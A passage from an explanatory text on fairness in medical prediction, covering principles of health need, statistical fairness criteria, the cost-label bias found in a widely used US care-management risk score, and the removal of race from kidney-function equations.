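Culyer would rather aim for equal health, without making healthy people sicker. Here that would mean spending everything on Charlie. Dawn would forgo 30 points of health, and Charlie would end up less than 2 points better off than if Dawn had gone first. Few people would accept that trade, and Culyer allows for compromise where greater equality lowers total health. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that any reasonable principle of need must be indeterminate, so some comparisons between patients would have no settled answer.

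Developers take a side in this dispute when they choose a label. A model that predicts death within a year would probably rank Charlie higher, and one that predicts improvement with treatment would rank Dawn higher.

### Treating like cases alike

Horizontal equity means giving the same care to patients with the same need, and vertical equity means giving different care to patients with different needs, in proportion to the difference. Both principles go back to Aristotle, and both depend on which characteristics are relevant. Culyer gives race, religion and gender as examples of characteristics that are usually irrelevant. HealthKnowledge, a public health textbook, says the same of age and sex, unless the ability to benefit depends on them. This exception is large because, in medicine, the ability to benefit often does depend on age or sex.

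Vertical equity also leaves open which group should get more. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, points out that when groups respond differently to a treatment, equal treatment rates produce unequal health. Suppose a drug cures 80 per cent of patients in one group and 40 per cent in another. Treating half of each group cures 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. A policymaker who wants equal cure rates would have to treat twice as large a share of the group that responds poorly. A policymaker who wants the most cures from a limited supply would treat a smaller share of that group than of the other. Both could claim to follow vertical equity, since both treat unlike groups differently.

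Treating like cases alike can mean giving people with the same need the same treatment, or only the same chance of treatment. A lottery gives them only the same chance, as does fairness software that decides partly at random. Manski observes that democratic societies usually insist on the same treatment, as with income tax, but accept lotteries for jury service and in randomised trials.

### Why recorded need differs between groups

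Grote and Keeling argue in *On algorithmic fairness in medical practice* (2022) that we need to distinguish the ways algorithmic bias arises in medicine and work out what each means for justice. The same is true of recorded differences in need, which can have at least four sources.

Some differences come from biology or ageing. Bones lose density with age, and women lose it especially fast after menopause, so older women have more fractures than men of the same age. An osteoporosis model should therefore select more older women than men for treatment. The evidence for this kind of difference is a known mechanism and a physical measurement that works equally well in everyone, such as a bone density scan. Once a clinic has a patient's scan, it can rely much less on the group average, which helps men with thin bones.

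Injustice can also make people ill, and unequal exposure to carcinogens is one suggested reason for Black men's high rates of lung cancer. Such a difference is clinically legitimate, though that does not excuse the injustice, and it should affect who gets a scan because clinics have to find the cancer whatever caused it. Researchers can distinguish this source from biology by checking whether the gap shrinks among people with similar exposures, incomes and access to care. The answer matters more for prevention than for screening.

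Unequal measurement or diagnosis can make groups look different when they are not, or hide a real difference. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. A model that relies on these readings will miss some patients whose oxygen is dangerously low. The hospital should correct the readings or use a blood test so that the error does not influence treatment. To find errors like this, researchers need to give a more reliable test to a random sample of each group, including people no doctor suspected of being ill.

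Missed diagnoses cause a similar problem. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes a 1970s US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state argued that young men drove drunk more often. Justice Brennan replied that the police might arrest reckless young men and escort young women home, so arrests were poor evidence of who drove drunk. Diagnoses are equally poor evidence of who is ill if doctors test one group more than another. Culyer holds that everyone who might benefit should have equal access to assessment, even though treatment should then depend on need. This matters for models used to decide whom to test, because people who are wrongly passed over may never get the diagnosis that would reveal the mistake.

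Finally, a record can be accurate but measure something other than what the decision depends on. Health spending, for example, is an unreliable sign of illness, because people with poor access to care may cost less than others who are equally sick. Such a difference should not change the decision. The hospital needs a different label, because recording spending more carefully would not help. An auditor can detect the problem by checking whether, among patients with the same score, one group is sicker by other measures.

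A gap between groups can have several sources. Suppose records show that 12 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of another have diabetes, but testing a random sample of each finds 14 and 10 per cent. The real gap is then 4 points, and the other 2 points of the recorded gap come from missed diagnoses. The testing does not explain the 4-point gap.

### When injustice also shortens lives

If injustice has made a group sicker, ignoring the difference denies care to people who need it, as equal lung screening rates would for Black patients. The right response is less clear when injustice also reduces how much people can gain from care.

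The life-years-gained model for lung screening raises this problem because its estimate depends on the chance that scans will save a person from lung cancer and the years the person would then have left. Suppose scans have a 0.25 per cent chance of saving each of two people. Ana would then live another 20 years, so her average gain is 0.0025 × 20 years, or about 18 days. Ben would live only another 15 years because of poverty, so his average gain is about 14 days. With the 16.2-day cut-off, Ana qualifies for scans and Ben does not. To have the same average gain as Ana, Ben would need a chance of being saved that is a third higher than hers.

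Coots and colleagues report a concern that, because Black Americans live shorter lives on average, the model may predict patterns in social conditions such as income instead of the benefits of scans. They classify this as a risk of label bias. That classification may be wrong, because if the life expectancies are accurate, Ben would gain fewer days than Ana, and better data would not change the ranking. The disagreement is about whether life-years are the right thing to count.

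The same history of injustice also raises Black people's risk of cancer, which increases their estimated benefit. The higher risk seems to have the larger effect, since African Americans are more likely than White people to qualify under the 16.2-day rule. But someone like Ben still misses out because of his shorter life expectancy.

Someone who defines need as capacity to benefit can accept this result, because screening people like Ana first adds the most years of life. But Ben then suffers twice from the same injustice, first by losing years of life and then by losing the scan. Counting deaths prevented would give Ana and Ben equal claims, but it would do the same for a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same chance of being saved, even though the 50-year-old would probably gain decades more. Many people would want a shorter life expectancy to weaken someone's claim when it results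 from age, but not when it results from injustice.

The proposal to calculate minority patients' life expectancy as if they were White attempts this. If Ben is Black and the calculation gives him 20 years instead of 15, this has the same effect as multiplying his benefit by four-thirds. But the adjustment is based on race, so it does nothing for a poor White person with the same prospects, and it may help a wealthy Black person whose life expectancy was never short.

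Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, would give extra weight to the health gains of less healthy groups, whatever made them less healthy. Culyer argues that people need health to flourish, and that there is no acceptable reason to prefer that some people flourish more than others. This approach avoids deciding which illnesses injustice caused, but somebody still has to choose the weight. In one of Culyer's examples, two groups differ only in that one lives in remote mountains, where treatment costs five times as much, so treating one mountain patient means five other patients go without. Culyer regards this as a conflict between principles of equity, which efficiency cannot settle.

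Explicit weights seem better than altered life expectancies, because they leave the estimate of benefit accurate. Ben and his doctor need that estimate when they discuss whether a scan is worthwhile. If poverty has left him with heart disease, an operation on his lungs is more dangerous, and overstating his health in the calculation could lead to harmful treatment.

### What calibration and error rates can show

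Philosophers have tried to work out which statistical criteria, if any, an algorithm must meet to be fair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven and argues that only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition. In Hedden's main example, each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to the people in either room. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

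| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 12 coins at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 coins at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the gaps. Room B has more coins whose chance of landing heads is close to 50 per cent, which are harder to predict. In medicine, the equivalent would be a group with more borderline cases. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but do not make an algorithm unfair. Any unfairness may lie in society or in how people use the predictions.

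The coins come with correct labels, whereas a clinical model has to estimate each patient's risk from records that may be worse for one group. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. Even if that is right, the coin example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair.

Hellman thinks calibration is the wrong kind of criterion for fairness. Equal accuracy for two groups bears on what a doctor should believe, but fairness usually concerns what the doctor does. In one of Hellman's examples, a paediatrician recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment, so the right threshold for giving the shots is very low.

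Hellman therefore looks at the balance between kinds of error. In an invented disease test, a positive result is right about 75 per cent of the time for both Greens and Blues. But the test misses 9 per cent of sick Greens and 58 per cent of sick Blues, and it gives false alarms to 59 per cent of healthy Greens and 8 per cent of healthy Blues. The main risk is therefore unnecessary treatment for Greens and going untreated for Blues. Hellman argues that such an imbalance isn't unfair in itself, but is a reason to suspect biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice. The imbalance in this example could have an innocent explanation, because 66 per cent of Greens are sick, compared with 38 per cent of Blues. Hellman and Hedden largely agree on error rates.

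Calibration has other critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and says there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the common claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose that, among women with a score of 10 per cent, 10 per cent have the disease. If a fifth of these women have a family history of it, their rate could be 18 per cent and the others' 8 per cent. The score is calibrated for women overall, but too low for those with a family history and too high for those without one.

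Everyone belongs to many groups, and Hu argues that only a perfect model could be calibrated for all of them. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. This problem also affects the life-years model, because Ben's life expectancy depends on whether the calculation groups him by race, income, neighbourhood or current health.

None of these criteria can identify the source of a group difference, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes.

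### Equal rates among patients with equal need

Conditional statistical parity is another name for conditional demographic parity, the softer form of parity that allows for legitimate differences. If L stands for the factors on which patients must match, the requirement is

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = b)

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) defines L as the factors that people consider legitimate. If L is need, the formula expresses horizontal equity. Health economists have long used a similar idea to study health systems, and a handbook chapter by Wagstaff and van Doorslaer (2000) covers statistical tests for inequity in the use of care.

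The result depends on what L contains. Suppose two groups, X and Y, each include 400 people with a lung cancer risk above 2 per cent. All 400 in group X would gain at least 16.2 days of life from scans. In group Y, only 200 would, because the others have shorter life expectancies. Nobody at lower risk would gain that much. A clinic that scans everyone who would gain at least 16.2 days therefore scans 400 people in group X and 200 in group Y. The clinic fails the test if L is cancer risk, because it scans everyone at high risk in group X but only half of those in group Y. It passes with the same decisions if L is expected days gained.

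Any clinic whose decisions depend only on L will satisfy conditional parity, whatever L is. A hospital that chose patients by past spending, for example, would pass if L were past spending. If L is empty, the test is the same as demographic parity.

Conditional statistical parity therefore moves the dispute to the choice of variables. Some choices are fairly easy. Bone density belongs in L for osteoporosis treatment, and an oximeter reading belongs in L for oxygen treatment only after correction for skin colour. Life expectancy is much harder. It belongs in L if need means capacity to benefit. Someone who thinks that injustice should not weaken a person's claim to care would include only the part that injustice did not affect, but a patient's records do not separate that part from the rest.

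## How did a widely used risk score come to understate Black patients' need?

Many US hospitals decide who gets extra help with complex illnesses by predicting patients' medical bills. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted bills about equally well for both groups, but bills understated Black patients' need because hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

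### The programme and the score

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes aim to coordinate patients' care and prevent crises that would put them in hospital. Places are expensive, so hospitals ration them. The industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

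Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured, most commercially and the rest through Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Each year the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

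Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in detail. These researchers had its inputs, predictions and label, along with the patients' later bills and health records, so they could compare the risk score with both spending and illness.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research links to a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

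To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure does not show what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swap relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which no algorithm knows in advance. The swap also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so a sick White patient just below the cut-off stayed there. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the Black share of the top 3 per cent was 26.7 per cent.

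### How accurate predictions of cost became biased predictions of need

The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developers excluded race from the inputs.

Suppose treating a chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients, who get fewer appointments and operations. A model that doesn't use race correctly predicts that each patient will cost the same next year as last year. The hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. Each row has 100 White and 100 Black patients.

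| Chronic conditions | Cost per White patient | Cost per Black patient | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Nobody |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 | White patients only |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 | Everyone |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | Everyone |

The groups are equally ill, but 300 White patients and 200 Black patients get places. The model is perfectly calibrated for cost, since everyone with a score of $6,000 later costs $6,000. But at that score, White patients have three conditions and Black patients have four. Leaving out race does not help, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in treatment. If the hospital filled the same 500 places by number of conditions, and drew lots among patients with three, each group would get about 250.

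The real score was also well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this kind of bias harder to detect than others for that reason.

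Care for Black patients in the sample cost 12 per cent more on average than care for white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

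Everyone had insurance, so insurance alone could not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributes by making it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that race can affect care directly through discrimination or mistrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, more of them accepted recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

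Past bills also did particular damage as an input. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when a model with a flawed label does better without some of its inputs. Let Y be a patient's true need, Z the doubtful input and X all the other inputs, and let Ŷ be the cost prediction that uses both X and Z. If

Cov(Ŷ, Y | X) ≤ 0

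then leaving out Z makes the average squared error in predicting need smaller, or at worst leaves it the same. The condition means that, among patients who are alike on X, those with higher predicted costs are no sicker. For example, two patients might have the same diagnoses and test results, but one lives closer to a clinic and so spent more last year. That spending helps to predict next year's bill, but it says nothing about who is more ill.

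The three researchers tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using all 150 available inputs and the other leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only cost data can therefore reduce the bias somewhat, but without some measure of need, it has to guess which inputs to drop.

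### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

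| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The patients selected also had about 40 per cent more of the sample's chronic illness. They accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as the patients selected by the total-cost model. A hospital that cared only about preventing emergencies would use a model trained to predict avoidable costs, which also selected far more Black patients than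 the total-cost model did.

Doctors did little to correct the original score's bias. They made most of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent. The researchers say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9 per cent.

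After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. *Understanding racial bias in health*, a separate analysis, found a similar problem in models trained on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (2019), a nationally representative US survey, so the bias was not specific to one company's customers.

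### Why equal selection rates would have made things worse

Demographic parity would have given Black patients 11.9 per cent of the automatic places, matching their share of the hospital's sample, but the original score already gave them 17.7 per cent. For every 1,000 patients in each group, the score automatically identified about 45 Black patients and 28 White patients. Parity would have changed this to 30 of each, taking places from Black patients even though the score already underestimated their need.

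An auditor who compared selection rates could have wrongly concluded that the score was unfair to White patients. A common rule is that the lower rate should be at least 0.8 times the higher. The score fails this rule because White patients are selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions would fail by more, because it selects about 67 of every 1,000 Black patients and 25 of every 1,000 White patients.

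These rates differ because need differed. Selecting patients with the better label identified more of the illness and gave more places to Black patients, whose need the old label had understated, so improving fairness did not require sacrificing accuracy about need. Coots and colleagues, who reject many complaints about unequal selection rates, agree that the original score was defective and classify the defect as label bias.

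At the cut-off for automatic places, Black patients had on average one more active chronic condition than White patients. This comparison is more informative than Black patients' overall share of places, which could be considered fair in one sense because they had about 18 per cent of the sample's active chronic conditions and got about 18 per cent of the automatic places. The programme was for the sickest patients, and a group with more illness on average can make up an even larger share of the sickest patients than its share of all conditions.

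Fairness criteria still conflict under a better label, but debating which one to give up has little point while the label measures the wrong thing.

### Problems with counting diagnoses

A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, and diagnosis also depends on access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Compared with a label that also used blood tests, the model's predictions underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. This happened even though the model used race as an input.

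The size of this gap is hard to measure in ordinary records, because doctors order tests mainly for people they suspect of being ill. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, avoided this problem by using UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant. Among 186,449 people, 19 per cent of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range had no record of the condition. The share was 32 per cent for poor kidney function and 62 per cent for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline case. But models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer of the people with abnormal results and no recorded diagnosis than models trained on the blood tests did.

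Records can miss less illness in disadvantaged groups than in others, as Jeong and colleagues found for anaemia. Among participants whose anaemia was not yet on record, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have it recorded over five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived. The severity of the anaemia did not explain these gaps. Developers therefore can't correct a diagnosis label by adding a standard amount for each disadvantaged group.

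If doctors missed diagnoses among Black patients in the US study, the true gap in chronic conditions was larger than 26 per cent. The laboratory results suggest that the gap was real, though they too exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

### Need and benefit from the programme

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients would gain most from a care manager. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Some very ill patients may already have excellent care, or have conditions that better coordination cannot improve. Need can be defined as illness or as capacity to benefit, and the experiments on labels tested only illness.

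Good primary care can often control blood pressure and blood sugar, so if Black patients had more uncontrolled illness than White patients with the same score, they probably had at least as much to gain from the program. A hospital could test this by assigning places in the program at random among patients near the cut-off and comparing outcomes for those who did and did not get one.

The programme itself also complicates the use of cost as a label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the released data and found that cost, as a measure of illness, had quite different error rates among enrolled and unenrolled patients. One likely reason is that closer supervision leads to more treatment and therefore higher costs. A new model trained on those costs could assign higher need to patients whose costs rose because they were enrolled.

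### What has changed since 2019

The algorithm was Impact Pro, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was true, but it did not address the complaint that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. The researchers hoped that a future version would include better labels, but the company's reply, as Star Tribune reported it, mentioned no such change.

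Some health systems now build their own scores. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, describe one at UC Davis Health in California that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months instead of cost. An audit of 114,311 patients found that, relative to white patients, it still underestimated risk for several groups, including African American and Hispanic patients, and for people in socially vulnerable neighbourhoods. Unlike Impact Pro, the UC Davis score was miscalibrated for the outcome it was built to predict.

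UC Davis Health says it responded by choosing a threshold that would reduce the underprediction. A lower threshold can include patients whom the score wrongly placed just below the cutoff, but it cannot make anyone's predicted risk more accurate. The new label may also have problems. In the 2019 study, Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients but fewer outpatient visits, so a score based on emergency visits may partly measure poor access to ordinary care. That could be an advantage for a care-management programme, since care managers can help with poor access.

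Auditors also have better tools for comparing labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues used. With records from only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, the method could identify which label would produce the least bias. This would let a hospital check a label before paying for a full model, though the method can only compare labels that someone has collected. In April 2025, DiMe Society's *Improving patient outcomes* announced a free toolkit, based partly on work in New York, to help health systems find and remove biased algorithms.

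*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends that developers and hospitals audit a score's label together, under independent oversight, before using the score. They would check what the label measures and for whom, and compare it with clinical records in each group. Hospitals should then keep reporting who enrols, because enrolment can be unequal even when places are offered fairly if some patients are harder to reach or trust the hospital less.

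Insurers face a harder version of the problem, because they sometimes need to predict spending itself. Medicare pays private insurers more for members it expects to cost more, so if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula can keep payments for that group low. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) used data on 4.4 million people to test formulas with fairer spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities. Building the targets into the formula and adjusting its predictions afterwards both met the targets without making the payment system less accurate overall. The fairness constraint partly substituted for a better label, but someone still has to set the targets using evidence from outside the spending data. Medicare has not adopted these formulas, and higher payments to insurers would help patients only if the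 insurers spent the money on their care.

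## What did removing race from kidney function estimates change?

Unlike the care-management score, which understated Black patients' need without using race, the standard equations for kidney function included race. For more than 20 years they raised the result of every patient recorded as Black, which made those patients' kidneys look healthier. In 2021 a national task force recommended dropping the adjustment. Many Black patients have since been credited with extra time on the transplant waiting list. But the change has also made some Black patients ineligible for drugs they previously qualified for, and the new estimates are less accurate for non-Black patients.

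### Why doctors estimate kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. A healthy adult under age 60 has a GFR above 90. A GFR below 60 for more than three months indicates moderate to severe kidney disease, and patients with a GFR below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant, according to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a policy paper for the US organ network.

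To measure GFR, a clinic injects a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and takes blood samples over the next 2 to 24 hours to see how fast it disappears. For routine care, laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, and convert it into an estimate of GFR (eGFR). But creatinine also depends on muscle mass, protein in the diet and certain drugs (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*). It can therefore be high in a muscular person with healthy kidneys and normal in a frail person whose kidneys are failing.

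Equations use age and sex to make up for some of this missing information, and they used to use race as well. The 2009 equation comes from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). With C for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here κ is a reference level of creatinine, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Below that level only the "min" term matters, with α equal to −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Above it only the "max" term matters. The same group published a replacement, described by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*:

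eGFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

with α now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The group did not simply delete the multiplier. It refitted the whole equation to the same data without race, so the other numbers shifted slightly too.

The multiplier dates from the first widely used equation, which came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study of 1999. Black participants in the study had higher creatinine than White participants with the same GFR, and the equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21 per cent. Its developers reasoned that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception with no basis in evidence. The 2009 equation reduced the increase to 16 per cent.

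The difference in creatinine could be real even if the muscle explanation is wrong. Other American studies also found it, but it does not seem to hold everywhere. An, Mokwatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, report that average creatinine in a US survey was 0.97 among Black adults and 0.85 among others. Among healthy South Africans in their twenties, it was slightly lower in Black participants (0.72) than in White participants (0.76). The comparison is loose because the two samples also differ in age and health, but it is a reason to doubt that one multiplier could suit Black people everywhere.

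### A patient near the transplant threshold

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the 2009 equation gives 141 × (3.6/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^55, or about 17.9. If he is recorded as Black, the multiplier raises this to about 20.8. The 2021 equation gives 19.1 whatever his race.

These small differences matter because waiting time has a large effect on who is offered a donor kidney, and a patient who is not on dialysis can start building it up only when the estimate is 20 or below. Under the 2009 equation, this man would qualify if he were White but not if he were Black. A 55-year-old Black man had to reach a creatinine level of about 3.7 to qualify, and any other man of that age about 3.3. The 2021 equation sets the level at about 3.5 for both, so Black men qualify earlier than before and other men later.

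Suppose the man is Black and his estimate falls by 1 point a year. He reached 20 about eleven months ago by the 2021 equation, but will not reach it for another nine months or so by the 2009 equation. He would therefore have lost about 20 months of waiting time under the old equation, and more if its higher estimate also delayed his referral to a specialist.

### Errors in each group

Inker and colleagues compared the equations' estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 studies, of whom 579 were Black. The table shows the median error in each group. Because of rounding, the two errors do not always add up exactly to the gap.

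| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, 2009 equation with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, without race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
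| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

The 2021 creatinine equation, which omits race, underestimated kidney function in Black participants by almost as much as the previous equation had overestimated it. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9 mL/min/1.73 m². The difference in error between the two groups more than doubled.

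No race-free equation based on creatinine could have closed that gap. Suppose that, among people of the same age, sex and creatinine level, real GFR averages 54 in Black patients and 46 in others. The equation has to give them all the same estimate. An estimate of 46 would be 8 points too low for Black patients on average, while 50 would be 4 too low for them and 4 too high for everyone else. Any estimate between 46 and 54 leaves 8 points of error to divide between the two groups, much as demographic parity leaves a fixed amount of error when base rates differ. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by refitting the equation with the weight of Black participants set anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, which shifted error from one group to the other without changing the gap.

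The 2009 equation's race multiplier was also too large for these participants. Deleting it shifted Black participants' median error by 10.8 points, but a shift of 3.2 points would have matched the other participants' error. By rough interpolation, a multiplier of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same error, but the 2021 equation has no race multiplier.

Two details of the study weaken the common claim that the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function. When the researchers adjusted for differences in how the underlying studies measured GFR, the equation was accurate on average for Black participants and too low for the others, and the gap between the two groups was unchanged. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the comparison had a measured GFR below 30, so the study provides very little direct evidence about the equations' accuracy for Black patients near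 20, where the transplant rule applies.

Average errors also don't show how far off an individual's estimate can be. Under the 2009 equation, the estimate was more than 30 per cent away from the measured value for 15 per cent of Black participants and 10.5 per cent of others. Under the 2021 equation, the figures were 13 and 13.5 per cent. By this measure the groups are now almost equal, partly because the estimates got worse for non-Black participants, who were the larger group.

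Inker and colleagues also projected that, across the United States, the 2021 creatinine equation would classify about 600,000 more Black adults and about 3.1 million fewer adults of other races as having chronic kidney disease. Some of those 3.1 million would lose a mistaken diagnosis, but others would lose a correct one because the new equation tends to overestimate their kidney function.

### A second blood marker

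Cystatin C is a protein that almost all cells make and the kidneys filter out. Muscle and diet do not affect its level, which varies less with race than creatinine does. But smoking, inflammation, obesity, thyroid problems and steroid drugs can change it. Because errors in the two markers mostly have different causes, combining the markers often cancels part of the error.

Costa e Silva and colleagues describe a study of 1,200 cancer patients that shows both the benefit and the limits of combining creatinine with cystatin C. In obese patients, the creatinine estimate was 4.5 points too high and the cystatin C estimate 6.9 too low, but the combined estimate was only 1.1 too low. In very thin patients, the creatinine estimate was 16.8 points too high because they had so little muscle. The combined estimate was still 8.9 too high, and cystatin C alone did best, at 1.4 too high. The creatinine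 error in very thin patients was more than four times the average error of either the 2009 or the 2021 equation for Black patients.

In Inker and colleagues' comparison, adding cystatin C to the race-free equation cut the gap in error between Black and non-Black participants from 7.6 to 3.0 points. With the combined equation, fewer than one in ten estimates in either group was off by more than 30 per cent. An equation using cystatin C alone had an even smaller gap, but more of its estimates had errors that large.

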